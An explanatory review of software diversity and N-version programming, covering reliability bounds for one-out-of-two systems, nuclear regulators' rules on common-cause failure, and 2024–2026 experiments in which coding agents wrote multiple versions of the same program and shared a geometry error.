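Faster computers have made long tests more practical. A thousand machines, each testing one demand a minute, would run 460 million in less than a year. But as Littlewood and Strigini point out, doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then limit what anyone can claim. Suppose there is one chance in ten thousand that the simulation leaves out a kind of emergency that makes up 1 per cent of real demands and makes both channels fail. That possibility alone adds 10⁻⁶ to the expected pfd, a hundred times the target. Littlewood and Rushby think it is feasible to gather strong test evidence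 for pfds down to about 10⁻⁴.

### Three ordinary versions or one good one

A buyer who cannot learn how reliable a diverse system is can still ask whether diversity is the best use of the money. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that it often is. According to Littlewood and colleagues, he argued that three versions of ordinary quality will outperform one state-of-the-art version that took the same effort, even though the three versions' failures are dependent. He also expected the advantage to grow as the required reliability rises.

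Existing experiments show how reliable a single version would have to be to match a group of diverse versions. In Knight and Leveson's data, it would have to fail 19 times less often than the average version to match groups of three. The 27 programs average that failure rate only after the worst 12 are removed. In NASA's study of twenty versions, an improvement of two to five times would have been enough in the four conditions where single versions were most reliable.

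Hatton's second claim, that better development makes diversity more valuable, has mixed support. Littlewood and colleagues imitated a poorer development process by removing the best of the 27 programs instead of the worst. As the number removed rose from 6 to 18, the gain from voting fell from 15 to 8, which fits the claim. The NASA data and a simulation by Djambazov and Popov show the opposite trend. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can rely on diversity always being the more cost-effective choice.

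According to Lee Pike's blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha asked in 2001 how to spend a limited amount of time and money, and found that one version is almost always better than three.

Whether three versions are more reliable than one version built with the same budget depends on how much a single version improves with extra effort. Suppose one unit of money buys a version that fails on one input in a thousand, and each further unit halves the failure rate. Three units then buy a single version with a failure probability of 0.00025. Three versions at one unit each would fail with probability 0.000003 if they were independent, but with probability 0.00028 if the difficulty lay in 1 per cent of inputs, as in the earlier example. The single version is then slightly better. If each further unit reduced failures tenfold, the single version would reach 0.00001,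 and the three versions would have to be close to independent to be more reliable. Neither experiment included a single team with the budget of three, so neither measured how much a version improves with extra effort.

Several versions also reduce the work of testing, because testers can compare them with each other. Bishop reports that researchers who retested the PODS reactor programs this way found 31 of 33 distinct faults. Two other experiments found the method as good as the alternatives, although it detected only 18 of 27 faults in one and 123 of 270 in the other.

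The buyer also cannot be sure how much a particular group of versions will reduce failures. In the NASA study, between 60 and 80 per cent of the possible groups of three versions masked every failure, depending on the operating conditions, while about one group in ten reduced failures by a fifth or less. Bishop thought that diversity gives most confidence when each version is already likely to be free of faults, and that it cannot replace careful quality control.

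### What a proof covers

The most thorough way to spend the money on one version is to prove that it meets its specification. But "formally verified" can mean several things. Littlewood and Rushby note that the analysis may cover only the abstract design, extend to the executable code, or even include sensors and the physical process under control. The proven property may range from the absence of certain crashes to everything in a detailed specification.

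This table compares a sound proof of full correctness with separately written versions:

| Source of failure | Proof of the program | Separately written versions |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake by one team | Ruled out | Usually masked by the other versions |
| The same mistake by most teams | Ruled out | Not masked |
| A compiler fault | Ruled out only if the proof covers the executable code | Can be masked if the compilers differ |
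| A processor design fault | Ruled out only if the proof covers the processor | Can be masked if the processors differ |
| A worn-out component | Not covered | Masked if the versions run on separate hardware, as identical copies would also do |
| A wrong specification | Not covered | Not masked if all versions share it |

A proof applies to every input, including those that most programmers get wrong, where diversity helps least. Diversity can help with faults outside the proof, such as those in compilers and processors.

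Wrong requirements, the last row of the table, cause trouble in practice. In February 2005, two engines stopped for lack of fuel on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled how fuel moved between tanks, and the one the system rated healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the chosen computer could not transmit, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both control computers had failed.

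Littlewood and Rushby trace the emergency to a mistaken idea of how to judge the health of the control computers. Neither a proof that each program followed its requirements nor a second set of programs written to the same requirements would have corrected this mistake. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring a condition taken directly from the safety analysis, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel between the tanks.

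Proofs also have no measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. A proof may justify much more confidence than testing does, but an assessor has to rely on judgement to express that confidence as a number.

### A complex channel beside a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to combine the two kinds of evidence for a one-out-of-two system, in which either channel alone can trigger the safe state. Channel A has many functions and is too complex for anyone to believe it is free of faults, but testing can establish its probability of failure on demand (pfd). Channel B does only the essential job and is simple enough that it may have no faults.

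They call B "possibly perfect". A perfect channel would never fail through a design fault, however long it was in use. (They leave worn-out hardware aside.) The assessor does not claim that B is perfect, but estimates the probability that it isn't. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the system's pfd is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
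3. B has a fault or it does not, whichever demand arrives. If the two probabilities are known, A's failure on a particular demand is therefore no evidence about whether B is imperfect.
4. The probability that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore A's pfd multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

An assessor cannot find the system's probability of failure on demand by simply multiplying those of the two channels, because some demands are hard for both. The assessor would also need to know the covariance of the two difficulty functions. The new formula avoids the need for the covariance by assuming the worst case, in which B, if imperfect, fails whenever A does.

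Suppose that A fails on one demand in a thousand and that B has one chance in a hundred of being imperfect. Out of a hundred such systems, we would expect one to have an imperfect B. That system fails no more often than A does, which is one demand in a thousand. The other 99 never fail, because B responds correctly to every demand. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore at most 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵.

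Knowing that B fails on one demand in a hundred would be much less useful. Those failures might include every demand on which A fails, so the system's pfd could be as high as 10⁻³, no better than A's alone.

The figure of 10⁻⁵ is an average over systems that might have been built, but a plant has only one. If its channel B is perfect, design faults in the two channels can never make the system fail, but if B is imperfect, the pair may be no more reliable than channel A alone.

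The same reasoning can help in aircraft, where a simple monitor checks a complex program and another system takes over if the monitor raises an alarm. But the monitor can raise a false alarm. In May 1997, the main instrument displays of an Airbus A300 went blank while its pilots were struggling to recover from a series of stalls. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor was designed to treat such rates as impossible, so it classed a data connection as faulty and reset it. Because the monitor did what its designers required, a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented the failure.

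### Linked doubts

The product is a valid bound if the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice the assessor has only estimates, and the doubts about them may be linked. For example, if A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor may suspect that B's developers misunderstood it too.

Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that both teams understood the requirements. The estimates in the two cases are:

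| | A's pfd | Probability that B is imperfect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements understood (90%) | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Requirements misunderstood (10%) | 0.0091 | 0.091 | 0.00083 |
| Weighted average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.000083 |

Multiplying the two average estimates gives 0.00001, but the average of the products is about eight times higher. Most of the risk comes from the case where both estimates are bad.

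Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for everything that might defeat both channels. They assume that in this case A always fails and B is imperfect. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A is A's pfd and P_B the probability that B is imperfect, both estimated on the assumption that no such common problem exists. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with limits that British assessors already apply. With P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the system's pfd is then at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

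C soon becomes the dominant term. If better evidence brought P_A and P_B down to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would only halve. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that claims of extreme reliability may deserve scepticism, or that their own method may be too crude because C covers both real common faults and links between the assessor's doubts.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) developed an alternative that does not require the doubts to be independent. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, the doubts are 5 and 10 per cent. The chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most their sum, 15 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

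If the pfd in the remaining 15 per cent of cases were 10⁻³, the average over all cases would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 15,000 times the claimed figure.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed the requirement of perfection. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, they consider a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose pfd may be above zero but is small enough to make no practical difference. If a quasi-perfect B fails on at most one demand in a billion, the bound rises by no more than one in a billion.

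These methods come close to the kind of formula Butler and Finelli hoped for, but moderate testing can estimate only A's pfd. The probability that B is imperfect must be estimated mostly through analysis and judgement. Littlewood and Rushby think that values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing them. A single failure of B during assessment would show that B is imperfect, and the owner would have to replace the whole channel.

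Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even intensive and expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about such judgements.

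## What nuclear regulators require against common-cause failure

Nuclear regulators tell applicants to assume that one software fault has disabled a whole protection system and to show what else would protect the public. This way, regulators have mostly avoided having to estimate how likely such a failure is.

### Four divisions running one program

A reactor protection system monitors quantities such as pressure, temperature and the flow of neutrons in the core. If one of them passes its limit, the system trips the reactor, meaning it inserts control rods to stop the chain reaction. It also starts emergency cooling when needed. A common arrangement has four divisions, each with its own sensors, computer and power supply, and the reactor trips when at least two of them signal a trip. This keeps the plant protected if one division is under repair and another fails.

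Using four redundant divisions works well against worn-out parts. If each division fails on one demand in a thousand, independently of the others, three or more fail together on only about four demands in a billion. But the four computers usually run the same program. Suppose it filters out broken sensors by ignoring any pressure reading that falls faster than its programmers thought possible. If a large pipe breaks and the pressure does fall that fast, all four computers will discard correct readings and none will trip the reactor. Even if this happens on only one demand in 100,000, the system will fail about 2,500 times as often as it would from worn-out parts alone.

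Engineers call this a common-cause failure or, in older documents, a common-mode failure. It worried them less when protection systems used analogue circuits. Preckshot's 1994 guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, explains that engineers could then usually attribute such failures to slow processes like corrosion. These give maintenance staff a chance to notice the first failure before the last one, whereas a software fault can disable every division in the same second.

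A shared fault can also make the system act when nothing is wrong. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guide its staff use to review digital control systems, warns that such an action can be worse than no action. If emergency cooling starts in only one division while the display reports a full start, operators may need longer to understand the problem than if nothing had started.

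### How the American policy developed

Regulators were concerned about common-cause failure before reactors used software. In early 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor makers to check their designs systematically for common-mode failures. In its 1971 design criteria, it told applicants to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements". The criteria call for protection systems to use different functions or different kinds of components, as far as practical. They also require two independent ways of controlling the nuclear reaction, based on different design principles, such as control rods and boron dissolved in the cooling water.

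In 1979 the NRC's staff published NUREG-0493, a study of a computer-based protection system that Westinghouse had designed for its RESAR-414 plant. They concluded that redundancy protected well enough against random failures, but that separating the divisions physically and electrically was only a first step against failures that the divisions shared. Listing every fault that the divisions might share would have been an endless task, so the staff examined the plant's layers of defence, which they called echelons: the normal controls, the reactor trip and the emergency systems. They wanted these layers to be separate and different enough that no shared failure would have unacceptable consequences. Preckshot later counted the operators' displays and manual controls as a fourth layer.

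Computers made the layers harder to keep apart because one digital system can do jobs that used to need separate cabinets of equipment. The NRC's *BTP 7-19* (2010) acknowledges that the papers that shaped American policy in the early 1990s did not address this. A draft revision, the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2015), adds that no regulation requires the trip system and the emergency systems to differ from each other. The test is whether the plant as a whole can cope when a shared failure disables both.

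The staff set out their worries about digital systems in September 1991, in a paper called SECY-91-292, when makers of new reactors were submitting designs with computer-based protection. Their draft position of 1992, which the National Academies reproduce, called software design errors "credible common-mode failures" that applicants must include in the evaluation. In July 1993 the commissioners who head the NRC approved a revised version. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* gives its four points, which amount to the following:

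1. The applicant must assess the system's diversity and defence in depth (successive layers of protection that would all have to fail before anyone came to harm), and show that it has dealt with vulnerabilities to common-mode failure.
2. The applicant must analyse each postulated common-mode failure during each event in the plant's accident analysis, using realistic assumptions, and show that the design is diverse enough for each event.
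3. If a postulated failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a diverse means of performing that function or a different one. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to disable this backup too. The backup need not be safety-grade equipment if it is good enough for the job.
4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions, such as stopping the reaction and removing heat from the core. They must be independent of the safety computers and different from them.

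The plant needs the backup only if the analysis finds that a shared failure could disable a safety function, but it needs the manual controls regardless.

The commissioners softened the staff's proposal. They dropped the requirement that the manual controls be safety-grade and turned detailed instructions, such as hardwiring the controls, into general guidance. They also classed common-mode failures as "beyond design basis", so applicants may use realistic assumptions instead of the unfavourable conditions they normally have to assume for failures within the design basis.

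This classification is a little awkward. The NRC's glossary describes beyond-design-basis accidents as ones that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Yet the NRC also holds that traditional methods cannot predict how likely a software common-cause failure is. The policy is a compromise, since applicants have to plan for the failure but need not assume that everything else goes wrong at the same time.

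None of the four points requires a second version of the protection program. The diverse means can be an older analogue circuit, a separate trip system, or an operator with a switch.

### How different is different enough?

Preckshot gives reviewers a method for deciding whether two pieces of equipment are diverse. He distinguishes six kinds of diversity and ranks the ways of achieving each from most to least effective. The ends of each ranking are:

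| Kind of diversity | Most effective | Least effective |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Different arrangement of components |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of the same design |
| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as control rods and boron | Different response times |
| Human | Different companies | Different testers, installers or certifiers |
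| Signal | Different quantities, sensed through different physical effects | The same quantity, sensed by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program structure | Different programming languages |

Programming language comes last because modern languages offer similar features and have little effect on a program's logic, which fits the results from the contest programs. Preckshot rates a different processor architecture much higher because it forces the developers to use different compilers and supporting programs. Using different suppliers is a weaker guarantee of diversity because, in the most extreme case, two companies may buy the same circuit board from one manufacturer, relabel it and sell it as their own.

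He was cautious about separately written programs. He said "the great hope of software diversity" was that different programmers would make different mistakes, but he cited Knight and Leveson's experiment as evidence that they too often make similar ones. He called these data very sparse, although the NASA study of twenty versions had found the same thing by then.

The kinds of diversity have to be considered together. Preckshot would readily accept an analogue system as diverse from a digital one. Two digital systems from different manufacturers, running on different computers, also need either different software or differences in both their functions and their input signals. If one developer builds both systems on similar equipment, different software is probably not enough unless their functions or signals also differ.

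More human diversity is not always better. A company with little experience of nuclear protection systems may well design something different, but it may also make basic errors that an experienced company would avoid. Littlewood and Miller attached a condition to forced diversity, that the alternative methods be about equally good, and an inexperienced company may not meet it.

Some differences between redundant systems add almost no protection against common-cause failure. In relay systems, engineers tried to gain diversity by making one circuit trip the reactor when its current stopped and another when its current started. A program can reproduce that difference with a single instruction that turns "yes" into "no", but two programs that differ only in that instruction share nearly all their faults.

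Reviewers also have to check that the two systems are independent, because diverse systems can still fail together if one can disturb the other. Preckshot divides the system into blocks, the smallest parts whose internal failures can credibly be expected not to spread. Two programs on one computer rarely count as separate blocks, because a fault in the operating system that is supposed to keep them apart could bring down both. Separate computers can also disturb each other over a network, for instance if one waits for a message that never arrives.

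In 2010 the NRC published a further report, NUREG/CR-7007, for plants where the assessment finds too little diversity. The report draws on practice in nuclear power and other industries to set out three main strategies. Designers can combine fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital circuits. They can use different approaches within one technology, such as a microprocessor and a programmable logic chip. Or they can keep one approach and vary the architecture, for example by using two unrelated families of microprocessor. Designers add other differences to each strategy, and need more when the technologies are more alike.

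The report also offers a way to score the amount of diversity in a system. The NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked this method and that applicants should not rely on it alone. A high score shows that two systems differ in many respects, but nobody knows how much those differences reduce the chance that both fail together.

### One software failure during one accident

The assessment is easier to follow with an invented case. Suppose that a main steam pipe breaks at a pressurised-water reactor. The escaping steam draws heat out of the cooling water too quickly, and the colder water speeds up the nuclear reaction. The protection system should trip the reactor and close valves to isolate the broken pipe. Under the method of Preckshot and the current NRC guide, the analysis goes roughly as follows:

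1. The applicant draws the plant's control equipment as blocks. All four protection computers contain the same program, so the applicant assumes that the program fails in all of them and that no division sends a signal. Nobody has to say which line of code is wrong.
2. The applicant calculates how the accident develops, starting from realistic temperatures, pressures and power. There is no need to assume that a second, unrelated accident happens at the same time.
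3. The applicant looks for other equipment that would respond. American plants already have systems for the case where an ordinary disturbance calls for a trip and the control rods do not go in. Such a system gets credit only if it responds to a broken steam pipe and does not share the failed program.
4. If operators have to act, the applicant must show that they can do so in time. If the calculation leaves them 25 minutes and they reliably need 10, manual action may be acceptable. Their switches should connect downstream of the failed computers, because a command that passes through those computers may never arrive.
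5. The applicant calculates the release of radioactivity. For an accident like this one, it must stay below the regulatory dose limits, and both the containment building and the reactor's cooling circuit must stay intact. For milder events that a plant expects to see during its lifetime, the limit is a tenth of that dose.
6. If no existing equipment or operator action keeps the plant within these limits, the applicant has to add a diverse system, change the design or justify leaving the weakness in place.

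The applicant repeats this for the other events in the accident analysis. Some accidents leave operators no time to act. If a large cooling pipe ruptures, for instance, the core may need water before anyone can diagnose the problem. In the NRC's example, an applicant might justify leaving such a gap by arguing that the pipe would leak detectably before it broke, so operators could respond in advance. The applicant would need to support this argument with an analysis of the pipe's design, how cracks grow in it and what operators would do.

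If the normal controls and the protection system share a sensor, its failure may both start an accident and keep the protection system from detecting it. An accident may also alter sensor readings in a way that nobody foresaw. A second program that reads the same instruments would receive the same misleading data, so Preckshot recommends detecting important events through more than one physical quantity.

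He also sees a particular advantage in human operators, who can respond to events that no specification anticipated, unlike two computers that follow the same written requirements. Operators are slower than the automatic systems, however, and need accurate information and enough time to respond.

### When the applicant can skip the analysis

An applicant does not always have to go through these steps. Since a 2021 revision, the guide has matched the amount of work to the importance of the system. The NRC expects less analysis for the chiller that cools the control room than for the reactor trip system, because operators have other ways to deal with a hot control room and can shut the plant down if necessary.

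For important systems, the applicant can also argue that a particular common-cause failure needs no further consideration. One way is to test the system completely. The tests must cover every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between modes of operation, which is feasible only for very simple devices.

Another way to guard against common-cause failure is to build diversity into the protection system itself. Each part must be able to perform the safety function alone, without relying on common components. The parts may not share a power supply, memory or communication link whose failure could disable them all. They also may not share engineering or maintenance tools that could introduce the same fault into each.

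Different algorithms or logic can help to meet these conditions. But the NRC names both identical software and identical requirements as sources of common-cause failure. An applicant who relies on a second program written to the same requirements therefore has to explain why a mistake in those requirements would not make both programs fail.

### What changed in 2022–2024

By 2022 both industry and the NRC's staff wanted more flexibility. The 1993 policy required a diverse backup whenever a postulated failure could disable a safety function, even if the resulting risk was tiny. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076, 2022), Daniel Dorman, the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners on the staff's behalf to let applicants use risk analysis instead. Under the proposal, even a highly important system could do without any automatic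 backup if the analysis supported it.

Dorman writes that there is still too little experience to reliably estimate the probability of a digital common-cause failure. Plants' risk models do not represent software in detail and cannot show which of two design techniques reduces risk more. For the most important systems, the staff would therefore reject any quantitative argument that good design had made such a failure less probable. Applicants would instead calculate an upper limit on the added risk.

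The commissioners approved the request in May 2023 with changes, which appear in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*. They changed "may" to "must" in the staff's draft, so the assessment must demonstrate that a failure is preventable, manageable or insignificant for risk. They let applicants combine realistic accident analysis with risk analysis instead of choosing one. They also cited guidance for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant, and directed that the policy apply to every licensing route.

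The biggest change concerned the manual controls. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American industry's trade association, had wanted to apply risk analysis to this requirement too. Dorman reports that the staff thought this impractical, because without independent controls the operators could not take over if the computers failed. The staff suggested that plants with special circumstances apply for exemptions. The commissioners sided largely with industry. Applicants may now use risk information to decide which safety functions need manual controls, and may propose a different approach if the plant is equally safe.

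The May 2024 guide sets numerical thresholds for the new policy. A common-cause failure is not significant for risk if it adds less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage, and less than one in ten million per year to the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity. Ordinary good design, verification and testing are then enough. To calculate the increase, the applicant can assume that the failure is certain. An applicant who assumes a lower probability has to justify it and show that the plant still has adequate layers of defence.

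The calculation depends heavily on how often the plant needs the system. Suppose a safety system has to act once in ten thousand years and its software always fails when needed. The added frequency of core damage stays below one in a million per year if the plant's other defences fail on fewer than one in a hundred of those occasions. To stay below the same limit, a reactor trip system that has to act once a year would need other defences that fail on fewer than one in a million occasions, which would be very hard to show without a separate way to trip the reactor.

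The simplest calculation sets the probability of software failure to one, so it gives no credit for careful programming, a formal proof or a second version. It measures only the protection that remains after the software has failed. This avoids the problem Butler and Finelli identified, because nobody has to measure how often versions fail together.

If the added risk is above the limits, the applicant can still rely on design techniques or preventive measures other than a diverse backup, but the greater the added risk, the stronger the justification has to be. If that justification fails, the plant must have a diverse means of protection.

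### Industry's objections and the staff's replies

NEI was the only organisation to comment on the draft of the new guide. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* lists NEI's objections and the staff's answers. NEI accepted that applicants would at first assume the failure was certain, but did not want this assumption written into the acceptance criteria. Other parts of a risk analysis, such as fire modelling, already use pessimistic figures, and combining them can distort the result. NEI asked the staff to accept well-supported realistic estimates.

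The staff replied that there was too little data for a realistic estimate. They allowed lower values with a suitable justification, and said they might consider alternatives as experience grows. It is unrealistic to assume that well-tested software is certain to fail, and doing so may lead a plant to spend money on the wrong risk. But an estimate of one in ten thousand would look more precise than the evidence allows, and a whole safety case could depend on it.

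The staff and NEI also disagreed about how thoroughly an applicant must search for possible causes of failure before relying on something other than diversity. The draft required independent confirmation that the search was "correct and complete". NEI objected that nobody achieves completeness even in ordinary accident analysis, which covers only the most credible and severe events. The staff answered that diversity is necessary because nobody can guarantee a design free of common-cause failure, so an applicant who wants less diversity must provide more confidence in the design. The final text drops the independent confirmation, and the analysis need only be "sufficiently correct and complete".

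At NEI's request, the staff made a smaller change, adding watchdog timers as an example of an alternative to diversity, provided that the timer does not depend on the same software. A watchdog timer monitors a regular signal from the computer and switches the equipment to its safe state if the signal stops. It would not catch a program that keeps running and wrongly reports that everything is normal. Preckshot had also warned that watchdogs are hard to build reliably.

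EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, argues more broadly against relying on diversity, because it always adds complexity and is of limited value against mistakes in the requirements. The NRC, by contrast, concluded in its 2015 draft that such mistakes make diversity more necessary. The two positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different kinds of diversity. EPRI's objection applies to a second program with the same requirements. A backup that measures a different physical quantity, or protects the plant in a different way, has different requirements and may work even if those of the first program are wrong.

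The rules may change again soon. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance, with final rules due by November 2026. The order calls for safety assessments that focus on credible, realistic risks. This may strengthen NEI's case for realistic probabilities, but data on how often digital systems fail together are still missing.

### Sizewell B and the EPR

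Britain faced the same question with Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor that began operating in 1995. Its primary protection system runs on computers. Its secondary system uses hardwired magnetic logic instead of software, and can separately shut the reactor down for the more frequent kinds of fault. The plant's owner wanted regulators to accept that the computer system would fail about once in every ten thousand times it was needed. The regulators required extensive independent analysis and testing of the software before they accepted the system.

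Littlewood and Rushby later analysed this arrangement of a complex channel beside a much simpler one. Unlike the American approach, the British approach gives the software a reliability figure. But the figure is modest, and the plant also has the hardwired system, so it need not rely on software alone for the faults it is most likely to meet.

In November 2009 the British, French and Finnish nuclear regulators issued a joint statement objecting to the original design of the controls for the EPR, a large reactor that the French company Areva was selling in several countries. The systems that run the plant in normal operation were linked in complicated ways to the systems that protect it when something goes wrong. The regulators argued that if a safety system is there to protect against the failure of a control system, the two should not be able to fail together.

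For the British version of the EPR, Areva and the French electricity company EDF added a backup safety system that does not use computers. The Finnish plant at Olkiluoto also has a hardwired backup. The EPR already had computer systems of more than one make, so the British change added a different technology rather than another program. A hardwired system can have design faults too, but it shares no operating system or compiler with the computers, and it is usually simple enough for engineers to examine much more thoroughly.

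The International Electrotechnical Commission takes a similar approach in IEC 62340, its 2007 standard on common-cause failure in nuclear control systems. The standard favours independent systems that detect the same event through different measurements, because this can also protect against a mistake in the requirements for one of them. For example, a second system that monitors temperature would not need the faulty pressure filter that makes the hypothetical program ignore fast pressure drops.

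Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements, a plant must have a diverse means of performing the safety functions if nobody can show with high confidence that a computer-based system is as reliable as the plant needs.

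## Experiments with program versions written by AI, 2024–2026

The 27 programs in the 1986 experiment took their programmers about 48 hours each, or nearly 1,300 hours in all. The expense of this kind of labor kept N-version programming out of most projects that were not safety-critical. Derek Jones writes in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) that N versions cost around N times as much as one. He adds that people have started to experiment with many programs written to the same specification because language models can now write them cheaply.

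In June 2026 Jones told a system-safety mailing list about a paper with five AI-written implementations of a 23,000-line specification, each in a different programming language. He concluded that the problem of correctness had moved from the code to the specification. Martyn (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, replied that people with similar training make similar oversights, and that language models might likewise share weaknesses. He hoped for more research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety. In another message, quoted in Jones (2026), Martyn added that the paper's author makes no claims about high dependability or fault tolerance.

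### Galápagos: many versions of one function

*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) describes an early tool of the same name that uses AI-written program versions to guard against faulty compilers. A compiler fault can turn a correct program into a wrong one without warning. In July 2024, the widely used compilers Clang and GCC had 340 and 47 unresolved reports of such faults, respectively.

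Galápagos starts from an existing function, a small piece of a program that takes inputs and returns a result. It then works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the function and writes several variants of it, either in the original language, C, or in another language, Go.
2. The tool discards variants that do not compile or that fail the project's own tests.
3. A checking program tries to prove that each remaining variant returns the same result as the original on every input. It compares them in an intermediate form that the compiler produces before it optimises the code. The tool drops any variant without a proof.
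4. The tool joins the original and the proven variants into one program. All of them run on each call, and the program stops unless they all agree.

In a trial on 30 functions from six open-source projects, GPT-4o wrote 600 variants. Of these, 455 passed the tests, but the checker proved only about 170 of them equivalent to the original. It could not process some of the rest, and in others it found real errors that the tests had missed. One variant of a function from a cryptography library passed every test but gave the wrong result for the inputs 131,074 and 51,111,936.

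Ron and colleagues then tried the tool on three known faults in Clang. Each time, Clang compiled the original function incorrectly and the variants correctly, so the program stopped instead of continuing with a wrong value. A majority vote would have produced the right answer, since only the original was wrong.

A function with two versions takes about twice as long to run. The tool handles only functions whose results depend solely on their inputs and that have no side effects, and the longest in the trial had 34 lines. Compiler optimisation also removed some of the diversity, reducing the 170 or so proven variants to 93 distinct pieces of machine code.

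Each variant provably matches the original, so it also contains any design fault in the original. Galápagos therefore addresses a gap left by proofs about source code, but it does not show whether AI-written versions make different mistakes.

### The 1986 experiment with AI programmers

Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus, who had also worked on Galápagos, took up that question in June 2026 by repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, which are language models that use tools to write, run and revise programs by themselves. They used five agent products (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each combination of agent and model wrote the missile-launch program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

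The agents received the same specification, sample inputs and comparison function as the students. Nobody suggested an algorithm to them. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, twelve produced no usable program, five crashed, and only four gave a wrong answer.

The 48 versions then ran on one million random inputs. As in 1986, a version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the oracle's. The oracle was a new Python program, which Ron and colleagues checked with 82 tests of its parts. It had a shorter track record than the 1986 oracle, but 27 of the AI versions agreed with it on every input, so a serious error is unlikely unless all 27 made the same one.

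The table shows the results alongside those from 1986. The 1986 averages come from Littlewood and colleagues' analysis, and the other 1986 figures come from Knight and Leveson's data.

| | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures of one version | 698 | 387 |
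| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |

The typical AI version was better than the typical student version, and more than half of the AI versions had no detectable faults. But the failures were again far from independent. There were 429 coincident failures, 29 standard deviations above the number expected if the versions failed independently.

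In 1986, the observed number of coincident failures was about ten times the number expected under independence. In 2026 it was only 3.7 times, but most of this difference comes from a single AI version. That version failed 10,469 times, so its failures would often coincide with others by chance, and it accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, about 31 coincidences would be expected and at least 419 of the observed ones would remain, which raises the ratio to more than 13. The 1986 pool also had one very poor version, and leaving it out raises that ratio to at least 18. With both versions excluded, the agents' failures overlapped somewhat less than the students', but the two groups are much closer than the published ratios suggest.

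### The same geometry mistake in many programs

Most of the shared failures came from one error. Two of the fifteen launch conditions require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many AI versions found the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

The smallest circle containing three points is the same as their circumcircle when the points form a triangle with no angle over 90°. If one angle is larger, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle can be much bigger. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred at (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the specified radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

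The mistake occurred in all three languages and in several agent products. Of the 210 pairs in which both versions failed on some inputs, 121 failed on exactly the same ones. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions failing on the same 419 inputs and two others sharing ten more. None of the eleven admitted Codex programs failed.

A program with only this fault fails on 419 of a million inputs, so it has a 92 per cent chance of passing the acceptance test's 200 random inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's model defines an input's difficulty as the chance that a random version fails on it. The difficulty of those 419 inputs is about 0.375. In 1986 the highest difficulty was about 0.3, and only two inputs reached it.

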